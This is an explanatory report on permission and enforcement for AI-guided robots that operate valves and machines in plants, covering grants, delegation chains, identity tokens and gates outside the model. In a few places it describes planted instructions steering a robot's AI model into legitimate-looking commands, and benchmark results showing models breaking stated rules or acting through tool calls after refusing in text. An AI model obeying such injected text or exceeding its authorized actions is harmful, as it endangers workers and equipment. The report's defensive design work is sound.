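# Permission models for robots that can physically act on industrial equipment: who may act, under what conditions, and what changes in an emergency

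## What robots in plants can do, and why ability is not permission

A permission model for an industrial robot is the rules, records and devices that determine which physical actions the robot may take, on which equipment, on whose authority and under what conditions. Plants have long had such models for people. A refinery does not let every mechanic open every pump, however skilled the mechanic. Robots hardly needed permission models while most of them stood behind a fence and repeated one task. They need them now because companies have begun to bring in robots guided by AI models, software that learned from examples and chooses each movement using data from the robot's cameras and sensors. Some of these robots can move around a site and have hands, so they can reach valves, buttons and machine doors.

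### The layers of a plant

The equipment is at the bottom. In a process plant, such as a refinery, gas compression station or chemical works, this means pumps, pipes, valves and vessels. In a factory, it means presses, welding stations and conveyors. Instruments on the equipment measure conditions such as pressure, temperature and level.

The controllers, one level above the equipment, are industrial computers that read the instruments and send commands to motors and powered valves, often several times a second. If the level in a tank rises, the controller opens the outlet valve a little further.

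The safety instrumented system is separate from the controllers, with its own sensors, logic and actuators, so that a fault that disables normal control does not also disable the protection. Its only job is to bring the process to a safe state, a condition in which the hazard under consideration is under control. If the outlet valve of that tank sticks and the level keeps climbing, the safety system shuts the inlet at a preset limit. During normal operation it takes no action, sometimes for years.

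Control-room operators follow the process on screens, change its targets and answer alarms. Field operators walk the site, read gauges that have no connection to the control room, and turn valves by hand. Mechanics and electricians do the repairs, and a supervisor decides which jobs go ahead. Field operators matter here because many valves in an ordinary plant have only a handwheel, with no motor and no signal to the controllers. The controllers and the safety system cannot move such a valve, and often they cannot detect that somebody has moved it.

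A mobile robot with an arm is hard to classify here because it is a networked machine, like the controllers, but it physically reaches the equipment the way field operators do.

### What robots do there now

Most mobile robots in process plants only inspect equipment. At the Taweelah gas compression plant in Abu Dhabi, a heavy-duty robot from the Austrian maker Taurob now makes inspection rounds on its own, according to the state oil company ADNOC, which owns the plant (2026). It carries laser ranging equipment and thermal cameras, and engineers use its data to find gas leaks and hot spots. According to the trade magazine Offshore, Shell put an inspection robot from the maker ExRobotics on a platform 175 km offshore in 2024. The platform has no resident maintenance staff, and the nearest manned facility is 16 km away. The magazine describes repetition as the main benefit, because the robot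 follows the same route and stops at the same points, so engineers can compare readings between rounds.

Suppliers are also overcoming a barrier specific to these sites, which is that ordinary electrical equipment could ignite leaking gas. Mishra (2026) reports in *ANYbotics ships explosion-proof robots for oil and gas inspections* that ANYbotics has started delivering ANYmal X, a legged inspection robot certified for explosive atmospheres, to customers.

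Other inspection projects are still trials. The Norwegian operator Aker BP is testing a Taurob robot on Fenris, an unmanned North Sea platform that will not start exporting until the third quarter of 2027, according to Offshore's *Taurob robot begins trial run on North Sea Fenris platform*. If the pilot succeeds, the company plans to keep using the robot in normal operation, and Aker BP's *Robot inspections at Fenris* mentions support during incidents as a possible later use. An earlier pilot on the Edvard Grieg platform combined remote control with autonomous inspection, and that robot was also there temporarily, according to Aker Solutions' *Successful robotics pilot boosts remote capabilities in Yggdrasil development*. *Utilization of Robots for Autonomous Inspection in Offshore Unmanned Facilities*, a less promotional paper by Hara, Sakurai and Tanigawa from the automation company Yokogawa,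 describes users as making their first evaluations and concludes that neither vendors nor users have worked out realistic uses yet. The paper's own tests took place on a simulated platform.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that have a product to sell or a programme to defend. ADNOC's announcement, for instance, gives no figure for how often a person has to step in. Still, we can safely treat inspection as the established use. It is also easy to permit, because an inspection robot does not operate valves or other equipment, though it can get in the way or break down in a bad spot.

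Robots that handle material go a step further, and the best-documented examples are in car factories. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, the humanoid Figure 02 spent ten months of 2025 inserting sheet-metal parts for welding. Torka, in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, reports that the robot supported the production of more than 30,000 cars, though that figure reflects the production line's output more than the robot's work. The Turkish daily Türkiye Gazetesi, in *BMW, Tesla, Mercedes ve Hyundai harekete geçti! Otomobil fabrikalarında insansı robot dönemi*, reports that the robot worked 1,250 hours and handled over 90,000 parts, or roughly one every 50 seconds. In the same article, BMW vice president Ulrich Wieland concedes that the robots are still slower than people.

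BMW calls the Spartanburg work a pilot. The successor model, Figure 03, is now starting a different job there, sorting parts from large containers onto trolleys in the order the assembly line needs them. In Leipzig, BMW first tested AEON, a humanoid from Hexagon Robotics, in December 2025 and scheduled the pilot phase itself for summer 2026. Mercedes-Benz is testing the Apollo humanoid in Berlin on sorting, logistics and initial quality checks, with employees teaching it by remote control, and Hyundai plans to use its Atlas robots in Georgia from 2028, Türkiye Gazetesi reports.

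Using robots to turn valves is still mostly a plan. ADNOC and partners including Equinor, Petrobras and TotalEnergies are developing an "operator" robot strong enough to lift heavy equipment and precise enough to turn valves. People will be able to drive it remotely or let it carry out tasks autonomously. ADNOC expects it to be operational by the end of 2026. JPT's *ADNOC Touts Robotic Deployment With More to Come* reports the company's claim that it will be the first heavy-duty robot of its kind in upstream oil and gas.

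Electrical work has an older and much simpler example. To take a large circuit breaker out of service, an electrician often has to rack it out, which means winding it off its live contacts. A fault during racking can cause an arc flash, an explosive electrical discharge. Manufacturers sell motorized racking devices that do the winding while the electrician stands well back with a control. The device makes one kind of movement, on the breaker to which somebody has attached it, and a person starts it each time, so its permissions involve little beyond who may hold the control.

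### What industry expects of humanoids

The best evidence on where companies want to use humanoid robots next is a German survey, *Humanoid robots* (2025), from Fraunhofer IPA, a manufacturing research institute in Stuttgart. It collected 113 answers, 24 in interviews and 89 online, which press accounts often misreport as 113 companies. System integrators and component makers gave 55 percent of the answers, and potential end users gave the rest. Respondents could name several fields of application, and 84 percent named material transport. Machine tending (loading and unloading machines) followed at 79 percent, gripping complex objects at 62 percent, and using power tools at 45 percent. Machine operation and assembly were each named by 35 percent, and inspection by 22 percent.

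Operating a machine is riskier than tending it. Loading a blank into a press does little until someone or something starts the press, whereas pressing the start button sets the machine in motion, even if a person is inside. More than twice as many respondents expected robots to tend machines as to operate them, but the share expecting operation was still a third. The figure for inspection, the main use in oil and gas, is low probably because about three quarters of respondents came from the car industry and from mechanical and plant engineering.

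These are expectations from early 2025. Fraunhofer IPA concluded that humanoids were not yet mature enough for production and logistics, particularly where they would have to interact with people. Respondents most often named missing safety regulation as an obstacle (45 percent), and integrators were more concerned about it than end users (53 percent versus 35 percent). A year later, the institute's guide to the economics of humanoids, *Leitfaden Wirtschaftlichkeit Humanoider Roboter* (2026), put their productivity at 10 to 50 percent of an average worker's, depending on the process. In its simulation of a gearbox assembly, the robot needed 135 seconds, compared with 50 seconds for a person.

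Robots' slowness is a commercial problem and may well pass. Meanwhile, it doesn't protect the plant, because a robot that takes three times as long as a person can still open the wrong valve.

### From the caged arm to the mobile robot

For a conventional industrial robot, ability and authority are almost the same. An arm that welds car bodies is bolted to the floor inside a fence. When engineers install it, they program its few motions, assess the risk of each, and arrange for the arm to stop if anyone opens the gate. The program and the fence then determine what the robot may do, and this changes only when an engineer changes the installation.

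A mobile robot guided by an AI model undoes this arrangement in two ways. First, nobody can write out its actions in advance. John Keilman of the Wall Street Journal, in an article that Mint carried, calls the older machines "deterministic", since they follow fixed rules to a constant result, and the humanoids "probabilistic", since they work on statistical likelihoods. This appeals to buyers because the newer robot can adjust its grip when a part lies at an odd angle, instead of faulting as an older one would. Fox News' *BMW puts humanoid robots to work building EVs* presents AEON's ability to adapt to the unexpected and keep working as an advantage over older robots. It probably is one in a parts store, but beside a live process, carrying on after something unexpected may be the worst available choice. The risk assessor can no longer check this by going through a finite list of motions.

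The other change is in what the robot can reach. Industriemagazin's *Humanoide Roboter vor dem Durchbruch?* reports that the International Federation of Robotics defines a humanoid partly by its ability to work in surroundings built for people without anyone adapting them. A wheeled base with a good arm can reach many of the same controls as a robot with legs, and 56 percent in the Fraunhofer IPA survey preferred a mobile platform to legs. Older robots could touch only what their installers had put in front of them, while the new ones can, in principle, work any handwheel, switch or pushbutton at a suitable height, including those with no software that could block the action.

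One response is to put the fence back. Agility's robots at an auto-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage, Keilman reports, partly because a heavy two-legged machine can fall on someone, a risk unrelated to controls. Fraunhofer IPA's economic guide likewise finds material transport promising where the robot has an area to itself, or where the site has a safety concept for mixed traffic. But Fraunhofer IPA's *Robot Safety in Industry 4.0* (2025), based on a survey of 203 European automation professionals and 20 interviews, describes the move to robots without fences as accelerating. And for some jobs a fence cannot help, because the equipment is out in the plant and the robot has to go to it.

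Another response is to build weaker robots. Brad Porter, whose company Cobot makes wheeled robots with arms, told Keilman that his machines move at walking speed and lack a crushing grip. These limits are a sound way to reduce the harm a robot does by hitting or squeezing someone, but they do much less to prevent the harm it causes by operating equipment. Many valves need only a quarter turn and a start button needs only one finger, so a weak robot can still cause damage through the pressure in a pipe or the energy in a machine.

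### Capability and permission

This report distinguishes a robot's capability from its permission. Capability is what the robot is physically and technically able to do, and permission is what it is authorized to do on given equipment under given conditions.

The distinction between ability and permission is familiar from human work. A trained electrician can open any breaker on a site, but she is allowed to open only a few, perhaps those on today's job once the control room has agreed. She may not open any that feed the ventilation in a tunnel where a crew is working. Her permission can change from one day to the next, even though her skill hasn't, because the plant is in a different condition and other people are depending on it.

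Demonstrated skill is therefore necessary but not sufficient for permission. Proof that a robot closes a certain valve correctly 999 times in 1,000 is a good reason to consider giving it permission, and a site should require evidence of this kind. But that evidence doesn't establish whether the valve should be closed at a particular time. Permission also shouldn't expand automatically when capability does. If a software update enables a robot to work a new type of valve, the update shouldn't change the list of valves the robot may touch.

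On many sites, nothing physical stops the electrician from opening the wrong breaker. She holds back because she is trained, understands what the breaker feeds, and knows she will answer for the result. A plant that relied on an AI model to hold back in the same way would depend on the component whose behaviour is hardest to predict.

In an invented example, a robot called R1 has a wheeled base, an arm and an AI model that plans its movements. Pump P-101 has a worn seal, and two mechanics are waiting to replace it. Before they open the pump, R1 must close the suction valve, a hand valve on the pipe that feeds the pump, or liquid will run out as soon as they loosen the casing. R1 can drive to the valve, grip the handwheel and turn it until it stops. It can do the same to the suction valve of the neighbouring pump, which is in use, but running without liquid would soon damage that pump. Whether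 R1 may close either valve depends on things its cameras do not show, such as who asked for the valve to be closed and whether the shift supervisor has released the pump for work.

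## Who may act: grants, roles and delegated authority

R1 can physically close the suction valves of both P-101 and the pump next to it, but it may close only the one it has a grant for. A grant is a record that permits a named robot to do a kind of task at a place, within set limits and until the grant expires.

### What a grant has to contain

A grant is precise enough if someone who has never seen the robot can read it and tell whether R1 may turn this handwheel now.

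The robot's name alone is not enough, because a software update can change how R1 behaves without changing its serial number. *HDP-P* (2026), a draft specification from the security vendor Helixar Labs, therefore ties each record to a hardware identifier and to a hash of the AI model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's file. After an update the hash no longer matches, and someone has to review the grant again.

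The grant should describe the action with a verb and a direction. Permission to "operate the valve" would cover opening it, which could injure the mechanics once they have loosened the casing. The description should also include force and speed limits. The sample record in HDP-P allows a factory arm to pick, place and work its gripper with at most 50 newtons and 0.25 metres per second, and bars it from two zones. Identifying the valve by its tag number is safer than describing it, since a pump bay may contain a dozen suction valves.

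The grant must also show whose authority it draws on and who is accountable for the result. Even when software issues the grant, the accountable party must be a named person, because an AI agent doesn't face penalties the way an employee does (Shajari, *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, 2026).

R1's grant, invented like the rest of the example, could look like this:

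| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Robot | R1, by hardware identifier |
| Software | Planning model 4.2, by hash |
| Action | Turn the handwheel clockwise to the closed stop, once; no opening |
| Force limit | 40 newton metres on the handwheel |
| Equipment | Valve HV-101, the suction valve of pump P-101 |
| Place | Pump bay 1 |
| Time | Today, 13:00 to 14:30 |
| Conditions | P-101 stopped; its discharge valve closed |
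| Approval | Control-room operator agrees just before R1 turns the wheel |
| Issued by | Fleet software, on the shift supervisor's authority |
| Answerable | The shift supervisor, by name |
| Passing on | R1 may not pass this grant to another robot |

The discharge valve comes first because liquid leaking back from the high-pressure side could otherwise overload the suction pipework. The word "once" prevents R1 from returning at 14:00 to close a valve that an operator has since deliberately reopened.

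### The decision rule

A valid grant is one of six conditions for R1 to turn the wheel. For a robot r, an action a, a piece of equipment e and a time t, the rule is:

Allowed(r, a, e, t) = Grant ∧ Chain ∧ Mode ∧ Plant ∧ NoLock ∧ Approval

The sign ∧ means "and", so the action goes ahead only if every term is true.

*Grant* is true if a grant in force matches the robot, its software, the action, the equipment and the time. *Chain* is true if everyone who delegated the authority still holds it and passed on no more than they had. *Mode* is true if the operating modes of the robot and the equipment permit a robot to act; a machine in maintenance mode, for instance, might take commands only from the mechanic beside it. *Plant* is true if the process is in the state the action requires, which here means that P-101 has stopped and its discharge valve is shut. *NoLock* is true if no lock conflicts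 with the action. It would be false if, for example, another crew had chained the valve open because they depend on the flow. *Approval* is true if the right person has agreed, or if the action needs no approval.

No record is good enough to make up for another crew's lock. A score that gives points for a long clean record or an urgent job is therefore a poor basis for permission, because it lets a strong term make up for a weak one.

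The rule must also cover missing information. If the signal from P-101's motor drops out, nobody knows whether the pump has stopped, so *Plant* should count as false. Shajari's scheme similarly forbids any consequential action that the authority record does not list as permitted, and a checkpoint that can't confirm the current authority in time must refuse or restart the authorization. Under this rule, R1 will sometimes refuse a harmless job and keep two mechanics waiting. A refusal does far more harm if closing the valve would have stopped a leak.

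All six terms must hold at the moment R1 acts. If R1 gets its go-ahead at 13:05 and needs six minutes to reach the pump bay, someone may restart P-101 in the meantime. Shajari gives a parallel from share trading, where an order passes every check under version 41 of an agent's authority and then waits in a queue. Before the order goes out, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit and the version number rises to 42. A checkpoint at the point of sale compares the numbers and rejects the order, which must then be authorized again. *AgentCap* (2026), a scheme for software agents, likewise checks every link in the chain of authority afresh and never relies on a stored result.

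### Passing authority down

R1's authority starts with a person, the plant manager, who is in charge of all the equipment and delegates authority over the pumps in one area to the shift supervisor from 06:00 to 18:00. The supervisor releases P-101 for work and gives the fleet software, the program that assigns jobs to robots, authority over the pump's suction valve until 14:30, when the mechanics take over the pump. The fleet software then issues R1's grant.

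If the maintenance planner mistakenly lists the suction valves of both pumps in the job file, with a window from 13:00 to 16:00, R1 can still get permission only for P-101's valve, and only until 14:30. The fleet software can pass on only the authority it holds, and it has none over the neighbouring pump or over P-101 after that time.

*Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on chains of software agents, gives the general form:

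S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

Here p₀ is the human at the start, S(pᵢ) is what the i-th holder may do, S_role(pᵢ) is the most that holder's role allows, and ⊓ gives what two permissions have in common. For lists of valves, this is ordinary set intersection. A specific grant narrows the result in the same way. The resulting permission expires at the earliest expiry time in the chain. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for cooperation between agents, a credential cannot outlast the one above it, and revoking a credential also voids everything below it. *Bounded Agents* leaves the calculation to the surrounding infrastructure, never to the agent. That is sensible for R1 too, because an AI model that calculates its own limits can get them wrong.

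Proposals differ on how to handle a request for too much authority. The formula trims it. AgentCap treats it as malformed, and *DelegateGuard* (2026) likewise rejects it. In DelegateGuard's example, a program may send summaries of confidential contracts only to the user and internal recipients. When it tries to let a helper program send them to an outside web address, the system refuses before the helper's AI model has proposed anything.

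In a plant, refusing a job is better than trimming it. A job to close a suction valve and open a drain makes sense only as a whole, and if software removes the drain step without warning, the mechanics may open a pump that is still full. The fleet software should therefore check the planner's faulty file against the limit set by the intersection and return it for correction. If a job needs wider authority, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) requires a new grant from an independent authority, so that nobody can claim the old one covered it.

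The check also needs an agreed way to tell which of two permissions is narrower. AOS leaves this to each application, and *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for authorizing agents, likewise calls the ordering domain-specific. For example, "isolate P-101" may include opening a breaker in the electrical room, so it is not necessarily narrower than "operate valves in pump bay 1". Lists of tag numbers and verbs avoid the problem, but somebody has to maintain them.

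DelegateGuard limits delegation chains by giving each grant a depth that must fall at every step. A holder at depth zero can't pass anything on. R1's grant has depth zero, so if R1's battery runs flat on the way, it can't send another robot in its place. The fleet software has to issue a new grant containing the other robot's identity and software.

Intersection doesn't prevent damage from two actions that are each within bounds but harmful together. For example, two robots might each hold a valid grant to close one of two parallel feed lines to a boiler. The *Plant* term prevents this only if someone has made each grant depend on the other line being open. *Bounded Agents* adds a budget for the whole chain, with limits on quantities such as cumulative damage and the number of irreversible effects. AOS requires the budgets of all grants issued from the same parent to total no more than the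 parent's remaining budget. A plant could use such a budget to allow only one closed feed line at a time.

These very new proposals concern programs that call tools and read files. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that the early schemes agree on recording the delegation chain and narrowing authority at each step, but describes this as an intuition shared by a few sources and not yet a consensus. Narrowing is the least doubtful part, because it follows from the idea that nobody can grant authority they don't have.

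### A robot on its operator's account

Letting R1 log in as the field operator who looks after it is the quickest way to put it to work, but this gives it more access than it needs. R1 needs access to one valve for an hour and a half. With her login, it can also send any robot to any hand valve in her area, start standby pumps and silence alarms, all of which she needs to do over the course of a year.

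The planner's faulty job file would now go through. The fleet software would receive a request from an operator with authority over both pumps, and R1 would close the neighbour's suction valve with the pump running. Text that R1's camera picks up, or a manipulated message, could have the same effect. This is the first threat Helixar Labs describes, in which planted instructions lead the AI model to issue commands that look exactly like legitimate ones by the time they reach the motors. *Authorization Architectures* calls the general pattern the transitive delegation problem. The action carries a genuine login but is no longer tied to what the person authorized. In the survey's example, a program that only has to summarize a document should not inherit the right to change it.

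The log would also record that the operator closed the valve, though she was at the other end of the site. *Agent-ZTA* (2026), a model for securing chains of agents, notes that work on delegation stresses the need to distinguish the current actor from the person it acts for. A shared login removes that distinction. It also makes it harder to withdraw R1's access, because blocking the account locks out the operator.

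Intruders also use shared logins to get into plants. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), issued by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with the FBI and the departments of War, Energy and State, describes how attackers steal credentials in an office network and then use shared ones to cross into the plant's network. A robot that uses a person's login to move between the two networks gives attackers another shared login to exploit.

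### Roles, certificates and tokens

IEC 62443, the international series of standards for industrial control system security, already addresses the shared login. It calls for a control system to check the authority of every user, including software and devices, and to assign permissions to roles. Its stricter levels add supervisor override and dual approval. Under this scheme, R1 would have its own identity and a role, perhaps "valve robot, area 1".

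A role is easy to administer because it stays the same from day to day, but this also means it can't reflect the day's work. The role "valve robot" permits the same actions on the day the mechanics open P-101 as it did the day before. It therefore fits the formula above as S_role, the most that a holder of this kind can ever receive, while the grant specifies what the robot may do for today's job.

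The zero-trust approach goes further by no longer trusting a device merely because it is inside the network. It checks access continuously, based on identity, context and risk. CISA's guide supports this for plants but warns that applying office methods wholesale is "neither reasonable nor feasible". Plant equipment often runs for decades, uses insecure protocols, keeps few logs and can't stop for an update. R1 and its fleet software are new, however, so a site can build the checks and logging into them without changing an old controller.

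Inside the robot, the tools usually come from ROS 2, a widely used open-source framework in which the robot's programs exchange messages on named channels called topics. Its security tools, SROS2, give each program a certificate and a signed file listing the topics on which it may send or receive. This can stop a compromised camera program from sending commands to the arm. But the program that moves the arm uses the same topic to reach P-101's valve and the neighbour's valve, so topic permissions can't allow one movement and block the other. Helixar Labs makes the related criticism that ROS 2 authenticates the system but not the chain of people and programs behind a command. The company is promoting a competing specification, but its criticism is fair on this point.

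HDP-P is meant to fill that gap with a delegation token, a small file that a human principal signs cryptographically. The software that plans the robot's actions checks the signature, the scope, the hardware and the model's hash before each command, and writes a log entry before the robot moves. The check runs when the robot plans an action, every 10 to 100 milliseconds, and not in the much faster loop that controls the motors.

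The token also limits how irreversible an action may be. Class 0 actions, such as reading a sensor, leave no lasting change. Class 1 actions can be undone with some effort, class 2 actions normally can't, and class 3 actions are also potentially harmful. Closing the valve on P-101 is class 1 while the pump is stopped, since R1 can open it again. Closing the valve on the neighbouring pump takes the same movement but ruins that pump, because it is running. HDP-P requires the software to classify each action by the actual state of the surroundings, so the class may be wrong if the software's information about the plant is wrong. If an AI model does the classifying, the site is again trusting the component it wanted to check.

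In a Helixar Labs demonstration, the software blocks a planted command because it lies outside the token's scope. A planted command inside the scope, such as closing P-101's valve ten minutes early, would pass. A token shows that a person authorized this kind of action, but the other terms of the decision rule must cover whether the timing is right. HDP-P is a version 0.1 draft, and the company labels its application scenarios hypothetical.

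The US standards institute NIST is working on identity for AI agents more generally. It opened the project in February with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The project proposes a demonstration in enterprise settings that should lead to a practical guide, according to *Shaping the future of AI security* by the law firm Hogan Lovells. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. The project may well settle how an agent proves who it is and for whom it acts, which a plant could adopt for R1. Because it focuses on office software rather than industrial equipment, the plant terms of the decision rule will have to come from elsewhere.

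### Authority that shrinks and recovers

A token or role stays as it is until someone changes it or it expires. Shajari's scheme, Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA), makes authority depend on whether the evidence behind it still applies. A responsible person sets an authority ceiling for the agent. Within it, the system continually works out the effective authority, meaning how much of the ceiling current evidence and policy justify:

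A_eff(t) = F(A, X, E*, C, P), with A_eff(t) ⪯ A

A is the ceiling, and X is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. E* is the evidence that is both valid and applicable, C is the set of claims that this evidence supports, and P is the policy in force. The sign ⪯ means "no more permissive than". Effective authority can fall and recover, but it can't exceed the ceiling, which only an authorized person can raise.

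It is useful to distinguish whether evidence is valid from whether it is applicable. Suppose that engineers tested R1 on 500 valves in dry weather, and in January the pump bay is icy. The test report is still genuine and in date, and R1 has not changed, but the report is no longer a good guide to how R1 will perform today. ACCA could then reduce R1's authority to inspection, or require a person's approval for each valve, until someone has tested it on ice. A software update can also make the report less applicable, because the tests describe an earlier version of R1 even if the pump bay is unchanged.

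ACCA also covers cases in which the agent keeps its general authority but the basis for one action disappears. For example, an agent may be allowed to place orders of up to $10,000, and an order for $8,000 has passed a required compliance check. If someone withdraws that clearance, the order must not go out, even though the agent's limit hasn't changed. R1 is in the same position if the supervisor takes back the release of P-101 while the robot is on its way. Shajari describes a second version number for such cases, but the prototype doesn't include it.

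The prototype also ran only on simulated trading, with no robot or physical equipment. Those tests show that the program logic works as designed, but not that a plant could list everything its evidence depends on. Ice is easier to list than a worn gripper or a handwheel of an unfamiliar make. ACCA also assumes the ceiling has already been set.

### Levels of Earned Autonomy

Levels of Earned Autonomy (LEA) is a proposal for deciding how much authority a robot should get, and on what evidence. Eide and Holt (2026) describe it in *ARC*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They work for Wybe Labs, which developed both LEA and the certification scheme meant to feed into it, and so has an interest in seeing them adopted. Sites would first check the AI model's results on safety benchmarks, then have an independent body certify the whole robot, and finally authorize it for a job through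 LEA.

LEA classifies grants, not robots. Each grant binds one identified robot, one class of task and one site, so the same machine can work alone in a warehouse and under close supervision in a care home. A grant has five dimensions:

| Dimension | Range | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A0 (remote control) to A5 (open autonomy) | No route to A5 exists |
| Human contact | C0 (none) to C3 (clinical actions on the body) | C2, physical assistance, at most A2 with live supervision; C3 at most A1 |
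| Environment | E0 (controlled industrial), E1 (certified institution), E2 (private household) | Evidence doesn't carry over to a higher class |
| Learning | LM0 (frozen) to LM3 (learning across a fleet) | LM0 and LM1 at most A4; LM2, learning on site, at most A3; LM3 normally at most A2 |
| Status | Provisional, earned, suspended, revoked | Depends on continuing performance |

A robot that learns on site may behave differently after a month, so a one-time certificate isn't enough. The learning limits therefore allow it less autonomy than a robot whose software changes only through tested releases.

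A grant starts as provisional. To qualify for level A3 (conditional autonomy) for work near people in a care institution, a robot needs at least 400 supervised hours in that class of task at that site. Its behaviour must have required human intervention no more than 0.25 times per 100 hours, and it must have followed the prescribed fallback steps in at least 98 percent of cases. Any near miss, minor injury or more serious incident must have been resolved. If the robot's performance later drops below the required level, the grant is automatically suspended and falls by one level of autonomy. If an injury needs treatment, the grant is revoked.

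Eide and Holt say that these thresholds are proposals and "not empirically validated optima". Meeting them proves little about a robot's true intervention rate. A limit of 0.25 per 100 hours allows one intervention in 400 hours. If interventions occur at random, a robot whose true rate is three times the limit still has about a one in five chance of passing. To show with 95 percent confidence that a robot is within the limit, a site would need about 1,200 hours without an intervention.

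For valves, a plant would also do better to count completed operations by valve type than to count hours, because R1 may spend 400 hours driving around and close only thirty valves. An intervention rate includes only mistakes that somebody noticed in time, so a robot looks better when its supervisor is inattentive.

LEA grades danger mainly by how close the robot gets to people, which is a larger problem for plants. R1, alone in a pump bay, would fall under C0 and E0, the mildest classes, though closing the wrong valve could wreck a pump or, on other equipment, cause a release that reaches people far from the robot. HDP-P's irreversibility classes come closer to covering this kind of harm. A plant that adopts LEA would also need to grade the harm the equipment itself can do, and set lower limits on autonomy where that harm is severe.

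LEA's task classes are also too broad to authorize today's job on their own. A grant for "closing hand valves at this site" doesn't specify which valve R1 may close, or when. R1 would need both an earned LEA grant of that kind and the narrow grant for HV-101 between 13:00 and 14:30.

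## Where permission is enforced

R1's grant for HV-101 is a record on a server, which can't by itself stop the robot's arm from moving. A component between the AI model and the handwheel, called the enforcement point or gate, has to stop the movement if any term of the decision rule is false. The gate must run outside the model, and the model must have no other route to the motors, so that the gate can refuse any action the model proposes.

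### Why an instruction is not a gate

Telling the AI model what not to do is the easiest way to restrict a robot. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) develops this into a robot "constitution", a set of safety rules in ordinary language that the developer places at the start of the model's prompt. R1's constitution might include the rule that R1 may touch only the valve in its current grant.

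Rules given to the model as text are worth having if they make bad proposals rarer. But the model processes a rule as one more input, along with the job description and the camera images, and its output is still only a proposal. If the model breaks the rule, no other component enforces it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore doesn't treat the program that plans an agent's steps as a trusted decision-maker, and argues for checking every action instead of granting broad permission at the start.

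*Beyond Task Success* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that a model that refuses a request in text may still carry it out through tool calls. These are the commands a model uses to operate other programs or machines, such as a robot's arm. The review also cites a test of 16 software agents on 2,000 cases, in which no agent scored above 60 percent for safety. People can also manipulate robots run by language models into taking forbidden actions.

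### How well models keep to a robot's limits

The best-known figures on this come from *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), which tested the GPT, Claude and Gemini model families on the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark. Most of the team works at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini.

One part of the benchmark has 319 short written scenarios based on American hospital injury reports. The model must identify the likely injury, how severe it would be and whether a proposed action would help. Another part has 287 generated videos, and its tasks include identifying the last moment at which someone could still prevent the injury. The part most relevant to permission has 164 images, each with a rule about the robot's body or task. For example, the robot can carry 10 kg per arm, must use both arms for anything from 10 to 20 kg, and may not lift more than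 20 kg. The model must point to the objects the robot may lift, and any point on an object that breaks the rule counts as a violation.

On the written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury 92.3 percent of the time on average. The top models reached only 74 percent when judging whether an action was safe. Violation rates for the rules about the robot itself ranged from 38.6 to 75 percent across models. The paper's introduction gives a looser figure, that no model got below 30 percent, which Eide and Holt repeat in *ARC* as "30% or greater".

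These rates don't predict how often R1 would take hold of the wrong valve. The models only pointed at pictures and didn't move anything. The team had the images generated to stress the rules, and kept only those in which human raters agreed that at least one object broke the rule. The models are also a year old. Giving models more computing time to reason reduced violations, and a robotics model that the team trained on just 200 extra examples did better than all the others, so the rates have probably fallen since.

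For permission, the kind of error matters more than the error rate. The prompt stated the rule plainly, and the models still broke it. Errors were most frequent where the rule concerned the shape or type of the gripper, so a model can have the right rule and still misjudge whether an object falls under it. R1 could likewise be given the correct rule, that it may touch only HV-101, and mistake another handwheel for HV-101.

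Google DeepMind released a newer family, Gemini Robotics 2, in July 2026. One of its models plans the work and calls another as a tool to move the robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) also introduces a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe tool calls, recognizes impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. This is much closer to R1's situation than pointing at pictures, but the announcement gives no scores.

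*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new planning model outperforms its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The model also halted a humanoid when someone came close and resumed work once the area was clear. But when it had to judge from video how far a task had progressed, choosing among five bands of 20 percent each, it was right only 57.4 percent of the time. The mechanics at P-101 need to know whether the valve is shut or only nearly shut, and even a correct answer would not distinguish the two, because both fall into the top band.

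Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to use the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, which includes settings where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Closing a valve so that two mechanics can open a pump fits that description. Taken literally, the card rules out using such a model for R1's job, and at the very least the mechanics' safety can't depend on the model.

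### Three places for a gate

Permission can be enforced in the robot's controller, in the equipment's controller, or at the physical control. Each location covers different ways of operating a valve.

| Position of the gate | What it can refuse | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's controller | Any movement of that robot | Other robots and people; errors about where the robot is |
| Equipment's controller | Commands to motors and powered valves, from any source | Handwheels and other purely mechanical controls |
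| Physical control | Any hand without the key or release | Anyone who gets hold of the key; each control needs its own device |

Permission can be enforced in the robot's controller, which turns the AI model's proposals into motor commands. A laboratory experiment in *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) shows one way to do this. AI models interpreted the scene for mobile robots, and a separate program checked each proposed movement using reachability analysis, which calculates where a movement could take the robot. Only this program could approve commands, and no speed command reached a robot without its approval. The robots also had speed limits, supervisors and an emergency stop, and the paper warns against treating any of this as safety certification.

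The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists two gates that check other properties. Safety Chip tests proposed actions against rules about their order and timing, blocks violations and prompts the model for another proposal. Such a rule could stop R1 from closing the suction valve before the discharge valve. SafeGate screens the request first, then monitors whether the robot keeps to the accepted request.

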